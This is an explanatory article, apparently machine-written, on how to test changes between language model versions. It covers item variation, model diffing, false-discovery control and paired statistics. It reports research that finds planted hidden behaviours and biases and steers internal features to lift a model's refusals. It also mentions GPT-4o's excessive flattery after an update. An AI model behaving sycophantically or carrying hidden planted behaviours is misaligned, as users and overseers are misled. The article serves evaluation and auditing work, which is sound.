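ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, teaches the same lesson in its *Certified Tester Foundation Level* syllabus (2024). Under the heading "Tests wear out", the syllabus recommends modifying old tests and writing new ones. It makes an exception for automated regression testing, where repeating the same tests can still be worthwhile.

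The paradox also applies to language models. A developer who watches a suite throughout training will correct the faults it reveals, so a high score eventually becomes weak evidence about the faults that remain. This can happen even if the model was never trained on the items. In ordinary software, however, repairing one function leaves most of the others unchanged, whereas fine-tuning a language model adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so a fault that the developer removed last year can come back in any update. A suite for a language model may therefore keep catching old faults long after it has stopped finding new ones, which makes the exception for regression testing even more important here.

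Clark and Beizer give a tester different reasons to change the items, and the distinction Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues draw between debug testing and operational testing helps to separate them. Debug testing looks for defects to remove, while operational testing tries to establish that the program is reliable. Worn-out tests are a problem for debug testing, and the shop can deal with them by writing stranger requests. But operational testing needs a representative list, and strange requests would make an unrepresentative one worse. To estimate how many customers now lose a refund, the shop needs new requests that resemble what customers actually send.

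### Ways of varying an item

A tester can get new items in several ways, which differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Method | Example from the shop | What stays constant | What may shift unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws from a source | 200 requests from last week | The source and the rule for picking | The mix of products and complaints |
| Templates | Same request, new name, product and price | The structure, and the rule that gives the right answer | Difficulty, if the new values need harder steps |
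| Paraphrases | Same claim in other words | The facts and the right answer | Tone, or a detail that the rewrite drops |
| Altered format | Receipt before the complaint instead of after it | The facts and nearly all the wording | How easily the model finds what it needs |
| New languages | Same claim in Polish | The situation and the right answer | Accuracy of the translation |

The more a method holds constant, the easier it is to tell what caused a difference. If a shop's assistant grants a claim in one wording but keeps refusing it in another, the wording caused the difference. But paraphrases of old requests will never mention a product the shop started selling last week. Newly sampled requests can, although the staff may not know why the score changed.

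Templates are useful where a program can work out the right answer. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times one of two words appeared in a list, and had a computer write each list at random. With two words and 20 places there are 2²⁰ possible lists, or just over a million, so the model is unlikely to have seen a given one before. (Fresh copies of a public benchmark can serve as a check on that too.)

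Languages are an unusual case because lower scores don't necessarily mean the variants are faulty. If the translation is accurate and the assistant refuses valid claims more often in Polish, it is serving Polish-speaking customers worse, and the shop would want to know.

### How far scores move

Ball and colleagues ran each form of their counting question 500 times, with a new list each time. For lists of ten words, GPT-4 was right 89.0 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 96.6 per cent when it came after. For lists of 15, moving the question after the list raised accuracy from 61.2 to 88.6 per cent. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way for the 61.2 per cent figure, so chance in drawing the lists can't explain a 27-point difference.

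They also gave the questions to three weaker models, so readers can see what happens to a comparison between models. The table compares GPT-4 with one of the three, apparently GPT-3.5, on lists of 15 words.

| Form of the question | GPT-4 | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first, "mango" and "peach" | 61.2% | 61.8% | −0.6 |
| Same, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" | 53.6% | 35.4% | 18.2 |
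| Same, with "mango" in about 70% of places | 31.8% | 19.6% | 12.2 |
| List first, "mango" and "peach" | 88.6% | 55.6% | 33.0 |

A tester who used only the first form would have reported that the two models count equally well, while one who put the list first would have reported a large difference. The same happened with lists of 30 words, where the models scored the same on the first form and 30 points apart on the last. With 10, 20 or 40 words, GPT-4 led on both forms.

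The researchers also could not easily have guessed the direction of these effects. When each number in a list of 11 had a person's name attached, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 52 per cent at sorting the list but rose from 68 to 90 per cent at finding the median. When multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, the model was right 80 per cent of the time if the four-digit number came first and 69 per cent if it came second. For some other pairings, such as three digits and two, swapping the order made no reliable difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that experience with people is a poor guide to which changes will not affect a language model.

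Researchers had found signs of this earlier. Ball and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lu and colleagues, in which reordering the worked examples in a prompt could take a model from state-of-the-art results to chance. The *CASPER* study and the work on relevance judgements, both from 2026, suggest that wording still matters, though they varied the instructions around the items, not the items themselves.

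The counting results are weak evidence of how large the effect is today. Ball and colleagues asked direct questions without prompting the model to reason, and they acknowledge that counting and sorting may be particularly hard for this kind of model because every word in the list matters. They left open whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model less sensitive. A current model that writes out its reasoning might count 15 fruits correctly however the question is worded.

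Sensitivity probably also depends on how close a task is to the limit of a model's ability. In the GPT-4 data, moving the list to the front raised the score by about 8 points for lists of 10 or 40 words, and by 27 to 31 points for lists of 15 to 30. When a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its score has little room to vary. This is a problem for testers because items of middling difficulty are also the ones on which a new version has most room to improve or get worse.

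How much of this variation a test needs depends on what will vary in use. The shop can keep its system prompt fixed but cannot control how customers phrase their complaints, so a test with only one phrasing leaves out variation that the assistant will face every day.

### When variants count as equivalent

Varied items reveal uncertainty that a fixed suite hides by always using the same wording and the same facts. The main objection to them is that they add noise and may change the difficulty of the test, as happened to NAEP in 1986. The objection is only partly right about noise, because the variation was already there. Ball and colleagues point out that the usual margin of error covers only chance in drawing the lists, so it is a lower bound if wording also matters. The shop would still learn less from ten rewordings of one request than from ten separate requests.

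New test items make a comparison less clear only if the two versions answer different sets. Testers can avoid this by giving each new batch to both versions for as long as the old version is available.

The worry about difficulty takes more work to address. A person or a program has to confirm the right answer to each variant before anyone treats the variants as equivalent. For example, if a shop's policy limits the assistant's refunds to 100, a template that changes the price from 80 to 120 also changes the correct decision.

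Next, the tester has to compare how difficult the variants are. *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension* lists properties that affect how people process even a single word, including its frequency, its length and the age at which people learn it. Experimenters therefore often reuse the same or very similar wording across conditions. Changing the numbers in an item can also change its difficulty. GPT-4 multiplied two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 3.2 per cent of four-digit products right, so a template that lets the number of digits vary mixes easy items with nearly impossible ones.

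By this standard, some of the changes that Ball and colleagues call trivial are not trivial. Raising the share of mangoes to 70 per cent also raises the number of mangoes to count, and "aspidistra" is a rarer word than "peach". Moving the list to the front is a cleaner test because the words to count and the right answer stay the same.

The tester should then run one unchanged version several times on both the originals and the variants. Suppose the shop has a language model rewrite its 200 requests, and the old version consistently grants 150 of the originals but only 136 of the rewrites. The staff read the 14 extra refusals and find that nine of the rewrites omit the date of purchase. The assistant had good reason to refuse those, so the staff should discard them. The other five contain all the original facts. The staff should keep these because they show that the assistant's decision depends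 on how a customer phrases a valid claim. Discarding every variant that changes the result would hide a weakness the test is meant to find.

Variants that pass this check may be equivalent only for the model version that took it. With 15 words in the list, the weaker model in the counting study scored 61.8 per cent when the question came first and 55.6 per cent when the list came first, a difference just short of statistical significance. A tester might have accepted the two forms as interchangeable, kept the weaker model's score on the first, and tested GPT-4 on the second. The tester would then have found an improvement of 27 points, although the two models scored about the same on the first form and 33 points apart on the second.

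Running both versions on every variant avoids this mistake. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can still put new values into the old template, as long as the wording stays the same and the same random rule generates both the old and new values. The two sets of items will then differ in difficulty only by chance. New paraphrases, formats or languages may be harder or easier than the original items, so a retired version's score on the originals can't serve as the baseline for them.

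## The case for searching for differences

The two versions made the same decision on 178 of the shop's 200 old refund requests. Those 178 cost as much to run as the other 22, but showed the staff only that the versions mostly agree. A random draw of new requests would probably have produced a similar result. People who favour searching for differences object to fixed suites and random draws because both use most of their items where nothing has changed.

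They also object to the scoring, because a test can reveal only the kinds of change somebody thought to score. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about the tests developers run before a release. Anthropic contrasts these tests with how programmers review an update, using a tool called diff to see the few lines that changed instead of rereading a million lines of code. Model diffing is meant to do the same for language models.

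### Picking the items on which two models disagree

Researchers were choosing test items by disagreement before chatbots became common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used this method to compare programs that name the object in a photograph. A computer can easily run such a program on millions of photographs, but a person has to check whether each answer is right. The researchers therefore wanted people to check only the photographs that would best distinguish the programs.

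Researchers collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs and ran eleven image classifiers on all of them. For each pair of classifiers, they ranked the photographs by how much the two answers differed in meaning, so "chihuahua" against "watermelon" counted as a bigger disagreement than two breeds of dog. People then checked only the photographs at the top of each ranking. If a photograph shows a single object, two classifiers that give it different names can't both be right, so almost every check exposes a mistake. A larger pool gives the search more photographs to choose from without requiring more checks. The method distinguished between two classifiers that had almost the same accuracy on the standard test set.

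The technique is called maximum discrepancy competition, and researchers have since adapted it to language models. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses it to decide which answers people should judge. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

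Disagreements are harder to interpret when the answers are free text, because two different answers may both be acceptable. There can also be too many disagreements to read. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, for example by asking whether an internet company should charge poor rural areas less. They gave the requests to twelve models from four developers and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests, and on over 70,000 of these the gap was much wider. With that many examples, a tester also needs a way to identify what the disagreements have in common.

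### From examples to a tested description

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their procedure compares an original model with a modified one and produces written descriptions of how they differ, each of which has passed a statistical test.

The search starts with a large collection of prompts, which a program groups by meaning. For a shop, one group might be about late deliveries and another about damaged goods. Both models then answer the same prompts under the same settings, so a difference in topic can't be mistaken for a difference between the models.

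The researchers set aside some prompts from each group and all the answers to them. They show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the rest and ask it to describe the difference. This gives one hypothesis per group, for example "the new version asks for a photograph before it decides".

Another language model then tests the hypothesis. It is given the hypothesis and one answer to a prompt the researchers set aside, with no label showing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model and not the other. If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers will tend to get different scores. The researchers measure this with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores on the correct side of a random answer from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

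The last step corrects for the number of tests. One of their prompt collections has 135 groups and so produces 135 hypotheses. If the two models were identical and the researchers accepted every result that was significant at the 5 per cent level, about seven hypotheses would pass by luck. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to prevent this. It needs a p-value for each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least that strong if the hypothesis were false. The procedure orders the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

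k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / 135

and accepts the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. A single finding would need a p-value below about 0.0004, whereas if 108 hypotheses pass, the weakest needs only 0.04. The aim is to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are not real, at or below 5 per cent. Proposing and testing a hypothesis cost about nine US cents on average.

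### Planted changes and real ones

Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure can find a known change by telling one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to adopt a persona and giving the other copy no such instruction. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. In all 144 runs, at least one accepted hypothesis described the assigned persona, even though the researchers counted only prompts written for the other 35 personas. On average, 65 per cent of those 35 groups of prompts produced a matching description.

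This was a fairly easy test. One match in 35 groups counted as success, and an instruction to adopt a persona can affect almost every answer. The test also used these 36 personas because some others don't show up reliably in free text. A change that affects one answer in a hundred would be much harder to find.

They then examined three real changes to small open models. In the first, a Llama model had been trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. In the second, the researchers had edited a model's weights directly to change ten facts. In the third, other researchers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs. The Persona prompts concern values and personality, the BOLD prompts are designed to draw out stereotypes, and the TruthfulQA prompts invite common misconceptions.

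| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The most surprising result came from the edited model, which brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit had probably affected other topics. The Persona statements are usually scored by comparing how likely a model is to answer "yes" or "no", and by that measure the model had hardly changed. The search did better here mainly because it used whole answers. Both methods used the same Persona statements, so this result supports the complaint about scoring more than the complaint about wasted items.

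The results of a search still depend on its prompts. On the BOLD prompts, the model trained to forget Harry Potter left blanks and gave people the wrong roles, but the Persona prompts revealed no difference. A tester who had used only Persona would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

Acceptance also does not establish that every part of a hypothesis is true, or that the difference is large. Many accepted hypotheses combine several claims, such as that one model reasons step by step, states its ethical limits and avoids contradictions. Such a hypothesis can pass the blind test because one claim helps to tell the models apart, even if another is false. The difference can also be slight. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the accepted BOLD hypotheses had an average AUC of 0.59, only a little better than guessing.

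### Looking inside the models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes Anthropic's "diff" tool, which compares what happens inside two models as they process text. For every token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The method assumes that concepts correspond to particular patterns in these numbers, called features. A crosscoder is a separate program that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models and uses it to reconstruct the activations of both.

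An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between two models, because training favours features that help to reconstruct both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the feature dictionary for each model and prevented the features in that part from being used to reconstruct the other model. Each feature in a reserved part is a candidate difference. To find out what a candidate does, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was writing and looked at how the text changed.

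The researchers used this method to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. When they weakened it, Qwen answered a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to suspect that the political feature existed, but they hadn't known about the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the tool can find something nobody was looking for.

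Most of the features the tool flags don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend it only for a first screening. Results also vary when they retrain the crosscoder. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

The tool's value for version testing is unproven. Both main comparisons paired models from different developers. In preliminary experiments, the tool had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy, which is the pair most like two successive versions. Anthropic suggests the tool might have caught the excessive flattery that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update in April 2025, but did not test this. When Anthropic announced the tool in March 2026, it had not tried it on any leading model.

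Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, propose a simpler method that suits successive versions better. It uses only logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before one is chosen. Both versions read the same ordinary web text, and at each position the researchers calculate

change for a token = logit from the new version − logit from the old version

Testers can compare the scores, or logits, that two versions of a model give to each possible next token. They note which tokens' scores rose most at each position in a text, then count which tokens come up most often. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The two versions must divide text into the same tokens, and the tester needs their logits. A developer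 has these, but a customer who sees only the finished answers usually doesn't.

### Simple comparisons of answers

A customer can still compare the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried a basic method. They gave two models 1,000 prompts from real conversations and had a language model list the differences between each pair of answers. A program then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in a sentence.

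This did about as well as a more elaborate method in which a third model reads both sets of answers and a program compares the features the answers activate in it. Kempf and colleagues did not test Anthropic's tool, which needs access to the activations of the models being compared. Their result shows that simple methods are competitive with other methods that use only the models' answers, but it does not show how they compare with methods that use those activations.

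They also recommend reporting two numbers for every finding. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the described behaviour appears more in one model's answer than in the other's. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the description matches the right model. When they compared an ordinary model with a copy fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, the finding that the copy gave harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate, but its frequency was only 3.4 per cent, or 17 of 500 prompts. A single combined score could be the same for this finding as for one that applies to every answer but is barely more accurate than a guess.

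In one comparison, the researchers tested the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against a preview from September 2025. Both methods indicated that the preview used more tables, which Google had not documented. The researchers then counted the tables and found that the share of answers with one had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. A customer whose software expects plain paragraphs would want to know this.

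Both methods failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to show this assumption, and it rarely did even then.

### Agents that write their own questions

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the differences those prompts bring out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore built "diffing agents", language models that can send messages to the two models they are comparing. An agent starts from an everyday request, reads up to five answers from each model, and writes new prompts to follow up on apparent differences. After at most ten turns, it reports either a difference or that it found none. The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models.

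Some of the findings would have been hard to anticipate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons, it often added a suicide helpline number, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne. The team spot-checked its findings but had another model choose the most interesting ones, so these examples don't show how good a typical finding is.

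The team also planted changes that appeared only under certain conditions. In one case, a model replied in French whenever the prompt was shorter than 30 words. The agent found this change but put the limit at about 175 characters. Agents were generally better at identifying what had changed than what triggered it. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, one agent reported an unrelated difference.

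Access to both models helped most with subtle changes, such as answers that were 10 per cent longer than normal. An agent that could question only the changed model nearly always did worse. This makes sense, because an agent can't tell that an answer is 10 per cent too long without a normal one to compare it with.

The agents did no better than the simpler methods on the model that assumes its user is a woman. They reported real differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting, but missed the assumption. The team thinks this happened because the test model's training had changed many other things that were easier to notice. That may explain the failure, but a real update may also change many things at once, so an auditor could face the same problem.

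### Why searches produce false findings

The main objection to searching is that anyone who makes enough comparisons will find apparent differences that are due to chance. Suppose the shop's provider has changed nothing, and the assistant grants borderline claims half the time. An agent tries 100 kinds of borderline claim, five times on each version. For about seven of the 100 kinds, one version will grant at least four of the five claims and the other at most one, purely by chance. An agent that reports the most striking contrasts will report those seven as differences between the versions.

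Google DeepMind checked for this by giving its agent two identical models, and the agent rarely reported a difference. This is reassuring, but the test doesn't cover versions that do differ, where an agent can still describe the difference wrongly.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, measured how often such searches produce false findings. They tested several methods in which a language model questions another model and relies on its own judgement to report that model's habits. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour. They then checked each reported habit with 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rate, which is the share of reported habits that are false, ranged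 from 0.4 to 0.95.

These figures may not apply directly to version testing, because the methods were used to find the habits of one model, not differences between two. They also don't apply to the procedure of Pope and colleagues, which tests every hypothesis on prompts that weren't used to generate it. They are still a strong reason to test an agent's report before acting on it.

### Controlling false discoveries

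The simplest correction that Madras and colleagues tried spends half of the queries on searching and the other half on testing what the search found. It turns each p-value into an e-value, which one can think of as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the model has no such habit. The odds are set so that she can't expect to gain if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence that the habit is real. The conversion is

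e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester picks beforehand. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 50. Evidence from successive batches of queries multiplies, so two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25.

A rule called eBH then decides which findings to keep. If the search could have produced at most K hypotheses and the tester will accept a false discovery rate of α, the rule keeps the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of them reach at least

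K / (α × k)

With K at 100 and α at 0.1, ten findings would each need an e-value of at least 100. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, this rule works however the hypotheses are related, which is useful because an agent often tests several versions of the same idea. The rule lowered the false discovery rates to about the 10 per cent target, but the searches made 36 per cent fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

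Such losses occur partly because the tester has to fix K before the search begins. If the search tests only 20 hypotheses, ten findings would need e-values of 20 each, but the rule still requires e-values of 100. Madras and colleagues designed a procedure called DISCO to use the number of hypotheses actually tested.

In each round of DISCO, a language model chooses a new or previously tried hypothesis. The program sends a batch of queries, calculates a p-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result. It stops testing a hypothesis once the e-value reaches a cap or after a set number of rounds. In the experiments with language and image models, the cap was 50 and the limit was three rounds. When the queries run out, the program applies eBH, using the number of hypotheses it tested.

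Counting only those hypotheses would normally be unsafe. A lucky result for a false hypothesis could lead the search to try fewer others, which would lower the standard that the lucky hypothesis has to meet. DISCO avoids this by limiting what the model sees when it chooses the next hypothesis. It sees which of a few broad bands each e-value falls in, but not the exact e-values or the answers. The procedure then guarantees that

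false discovery rate ≤ α × A + K × P

Here A is the highest average e-value expected for a false hypothesis that stays below the cap, and P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the cap. A tester can estimate both by simulation and then lower α until the total meets the target.

In the experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods that guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 10 per cent. The researchers used a version of the guarantee that is calculated after each run, and they expect it to hold about 97 per cent of the time. The guarantee does not cover how many real habits the search missed or whether the reported ones matter. It also depends on the model staying the same throughout the test, so an unannounced update halfway through could invalidate it. The same steps should work for comparing two versions if every query goes to both, but Madras and colleagues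 did not try this.

### Confirming a finding and measuring how common it is

The same results can't be used both to find a difference and to confirm it. Suppose the two versions are identical, each equally likely to grant or refuse 50 of the shop's 1,000 archived requests and certain to decide the rest the same way every time. If the shop runs each version once, there will be about 12 requests that the old version granted and the new one refused. The old version's grant rate on those 12 is 100 per cent and the new one's is zero, but if the shop runs them again, each version will grant about six.

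Running the same items again can show that a result was due to chance, but not that its explanation is wrong. Suppose the new version really did refuse ten requests that the old one granted, and seven of them concern shoes. The staff may conclude that it now refuses more requests about shoes, when the real reason is that those seven customers hadn't attached a photograph. The same ten requests will support the wrong explanation every time. New requests about shoes, some with photographs and some without, would reveal the mistake. This is why Pope and colleagues keep all the answers to a prompt in the same split when they hold out prompts, and why Madras and colleagues check each finding with new queries.

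Even a confirmed finding doesn't show how many customers are affected. Suppose one update changes the decision on 50 of the shop's 100,000 archived requests, and another changes it on 20,000. A search that returns the 50 clearest disagreements will find 50 changed decisions in both cases, although the second update affects 400 times as many requests.

Selecting requests for disagreement can distort other rates too. Zhang and colleagues found that the requests on which models disagreed most were 5 to 13 times more likely to make all five of the OpenAI models they checked break OpenAI's published rules. An auditor who looked only at those requests would greatly overestimate how often the models break the rules. *Model-diff* (2024) tries to count how many inputs two models treat differently across a very large space of possible inputs. But that count doesn't show how often the models differ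 in use either, because customers send some inputs far more often than others.

To find the rate, the shop has to go back to a random sample. Suppose the search suggests that the new version is harder on angry customers. The staff draw 400 recent requests from angry customers at random and give them to both versions, and the new one wrongly refuses 40 that the old one correctly granted. That is 10 per cent. If angry customers send 5 per cent of all requests, the change affects

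0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or about one request in 200, provided the sample reflects the conversations customers really have. A shop with 10,000 requests a month would wrongly turn away about 50 more angry customers. To learn whether calmer customers are losing refunds too, it would need a random sample of their requests as well.

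## How much precision the same items buy

When the shop gave its 200 old refund requests to both versions, the number granted fell from 150 (75 per cent) to 138 (69 per cent). If those totals had come from two different batches of 200, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. Chance alone often produces gaps of up to 1.96 standard errors, here nearly nine points, so a six-point fall would be weak evidence of any change.

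But the versions answered the same requests and disagreed on only 22 of them, with the new version stricter on 17. If neither version were stricter overall, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 22 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 comes up less than 2 per cent of the time. Calculating the standard error from the difference on each request reduces it from 4.5 points to 2.3, which makes luck a poor explanation for the fall.

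The coin-toss calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, published in 1947. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided form of it for checking whether a compressed copy of a model has lost accuracy.

### Where the gain comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits a version's score on an item into two parts:

s = x + e

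Here x is the average score the version would get if it answered the item endlessly many times, and e is the random difference between one answer's score and x. If the version grants a claim seven times in ten, x is 0.7. A single run scores 1 or 0, so e is 0.3 or −0.7.

Let D be the variance of x across the item population, which is large when some items are much harder than others. Let P be the variance of e, averaged over the items. D causes data noise and P causes prediction noise. If a tester draws n items independently and runs each one K times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

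(D + P/K) / n

Extra runs shrink only the prediction term, while extra items shrink both.

Now take two versions, A and B. If each answers its own sample of n items, their errors have nothing to do with each other and the variances add up. The variance of the difference in scores is

(D_A + D_B + P_A/K + P_B/K) / n

If both answer the same items, their errors are linked, because an easy batch raises both scores. The variance of a difference between two linked quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Each version makes its own random draws, so the e parts have no covariance. Only the x parts do. Writing C for the covariance between the two versions' values of x gives

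(D_A + D_B − 2C + P_A/K + P_B/K) / n

Pairing therefore removes twice the covariance of the item difficulties, divided by n, and leaves the prediction noise unchanged. Wang splits the variance the same way, and both papers recommend the paired calculation because it adds precision using answers the tester already has.

### A worked example

Suppose both versions score near 0.70, and that D is 0.14 and P is 0.07 for each. D and P add up to 0.21, which is the total variance of a right-or-wrong score that averages 0.70 (0.70 × 0.30). Suppose also that the correlation between the versions' item difficulties is 0.9, and that the tester wants 80 per cent power to detect a change of 2 points, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

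A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that line in 80 per cent of tests, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. If V is the variance of the difference for a single item, the standard error is √(V/n), so

0.02 = 2.80 × √(V/n)

n = 2.80² × V / 0.02² = 19,600 × V

What remains is to find V for each design.

- With separate samples and one run, V = 2 × (0.14 + 0.07) = 0.42, so each version needs about 8,200 items.
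- With shared items, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126. Pairing removes twice that, so V = 0.42 − 0.252 = 0.168 and n is about 3,300.
- With shared items and ten runs each, the data part is still 0.28 − 0.252 = 0.028, but the prediction part falls from 0.14 to 0.014. V is 0.042 and n is about 820.
- If only the listed items matter, the data part disappears. At ten runs V is 0.014 and n is about 270.

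The table also includes separate samples with ten runs, and it gives the smallest change the shop could detect with its 200 requests at the same power.

| Design | V | Items per version | Answers per version | Detectable with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one run | 0.420 | 8,200 | 8,200 | 12.8 points |
| Separate samples, ten runs | 0.294 | 5,800 | 58,000 | 10.7 points |
| Shared items, one run | 0.168 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 8.1 points |
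| Shared items, ten runs | 0.042 | 820 | 8,200 | 4.1 points |
| Only the listed items matter, ten runs | 0.014 | 270 | 2,700 | 2.3 points |

When two model versions are tested on separate samples of items, repeated runs reduce the noise only slightly, because most of it comes from the items. Pairing results on the same items removes most of that noise. Prediction noise then makes up five-sixths of what remains, and repeated runs can reduce it.

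Repeated runs reduce the number of items needed, but not the number of answers. Ten runs of 820 shared items take as many answers as one run of two separate samples, and two and a half times as many as one run of 3,300 shared items. The best number of runs therefore depends on the relative cost of items and answers. If an item costs c times as much as an answer, the cheapest design in this example has about √(2.5 × c) runs per item, so ten runs are best when an item costs as much as 40 answers. A team that has thousands of old requests on file and a quick way to score them should run each one once or twice.

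When only the listed items matter, running each item more times works as well as adding items. If the shop's owner cares about only 50 particular kinds of request, 55 runs of each will give about 2,700 answers, the number in the last row.

The example's difficulty correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a score correlation of only 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.6, because prediction noise lowers the correlation between scores. That is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives for scores of leading models on popular suites. For versions with equal variances, the number of shared items needed at one run is the number for separate samples multiplied by one minus the score correlation. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the requirement from 3,300 to about 5,800, and one of 0.7 would lower it to about 2,500. Two versions from the same line probably resemble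 each other more than two rival models do, though a release built on new pre-training might not.

Miller advises that a new suite should have at least 1,000 items. This is based on an example that assumes no prediction noise, a difficulty correlation of 0.5 and a target of detecting a 3-point difference, and arrives at 969 items. The example contains an arithmetic error. Miller has pairing reduce the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, but under these assumptions it halves it to 1/12, so the right answer is about 730 items. The advice is still sensible, since most suites do have prediction noise and many testers care about changes smaller than 3 points.

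### Shared items and permanent items

The covariance in these formulas arises because both versions answer the same items, and it would be just as large if the items were used only for that comparison. The precision that seems to favour fixed suites therefore doesn't require keeping the same items from one release to the next. The shop could draw 3,300 new requests for every release, give them to both the outgoing and the incoming version, and detect a 2-point change as reliably as with a fixed suite of 3,300.

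This holds only while the old version still runs. Once the provider retires it, a team testing with new requests must again compare separate samples, which takes 8,200 items. Repeating the runs, however many times, would lower that only to about 5,500, because repetition can't reduce the data noise.

A fixed suite avoids the problem if the shop has prepared for it. The shop needs the retired version's result on every item, because a stored average can't be paired with the new version's results item by item. It also needs enough runs of the retired version, because nobody can add more later. If the old version answered each item only once, V can't fall below 0.028 + 0.07 = 0.098 however often the new version answers, and the shop needs at least 1,900 items. With ten stored runs per item and ten runs of the new version, 820 items would have been enough. A shop that learns of a retirement date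 should therefore rerun its suite several times before that date and save every answer.

Cost is another reason to keep the same items, since a fixed suite spreads the expense over every version it tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a suite of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At that price per contract, 820 new items would cost more than $3 million for each release.

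A fixed suite also reduces human grading. Comparing two versions on 3,300 fresh items means grading 6,600 answers, but with a fixed suite people can reuse the old version's grades and grade only the new version's 3,300 answers. Ten runs of 820 items would require 8,200 new grades even if the old ones were reused, so repeated runs are much less attractive when a person has to read each answer. Stored grades are reliable only if the graders' standards haven't changed. If this year's graders are stricter than last year's, the new version will seem to have got worse, so the team should have them regrade some of the old answers to check whether standards have changed.

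Fresh items also make long trends less certain. A comparison with 820 shared items and ten runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the shop does this at each of four successive updates, with new items every time, and adds up the changes, the errors accumulate and the total has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A fixed suite would avoid this, as would testing the oldest and newest versions on the same items. Suites that replace only some of their items fall in between.

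### Measurements on real suites

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many suites and pairs of models, using millions of item-level results. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems, the paper gives the score difference needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Analysis | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 to 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
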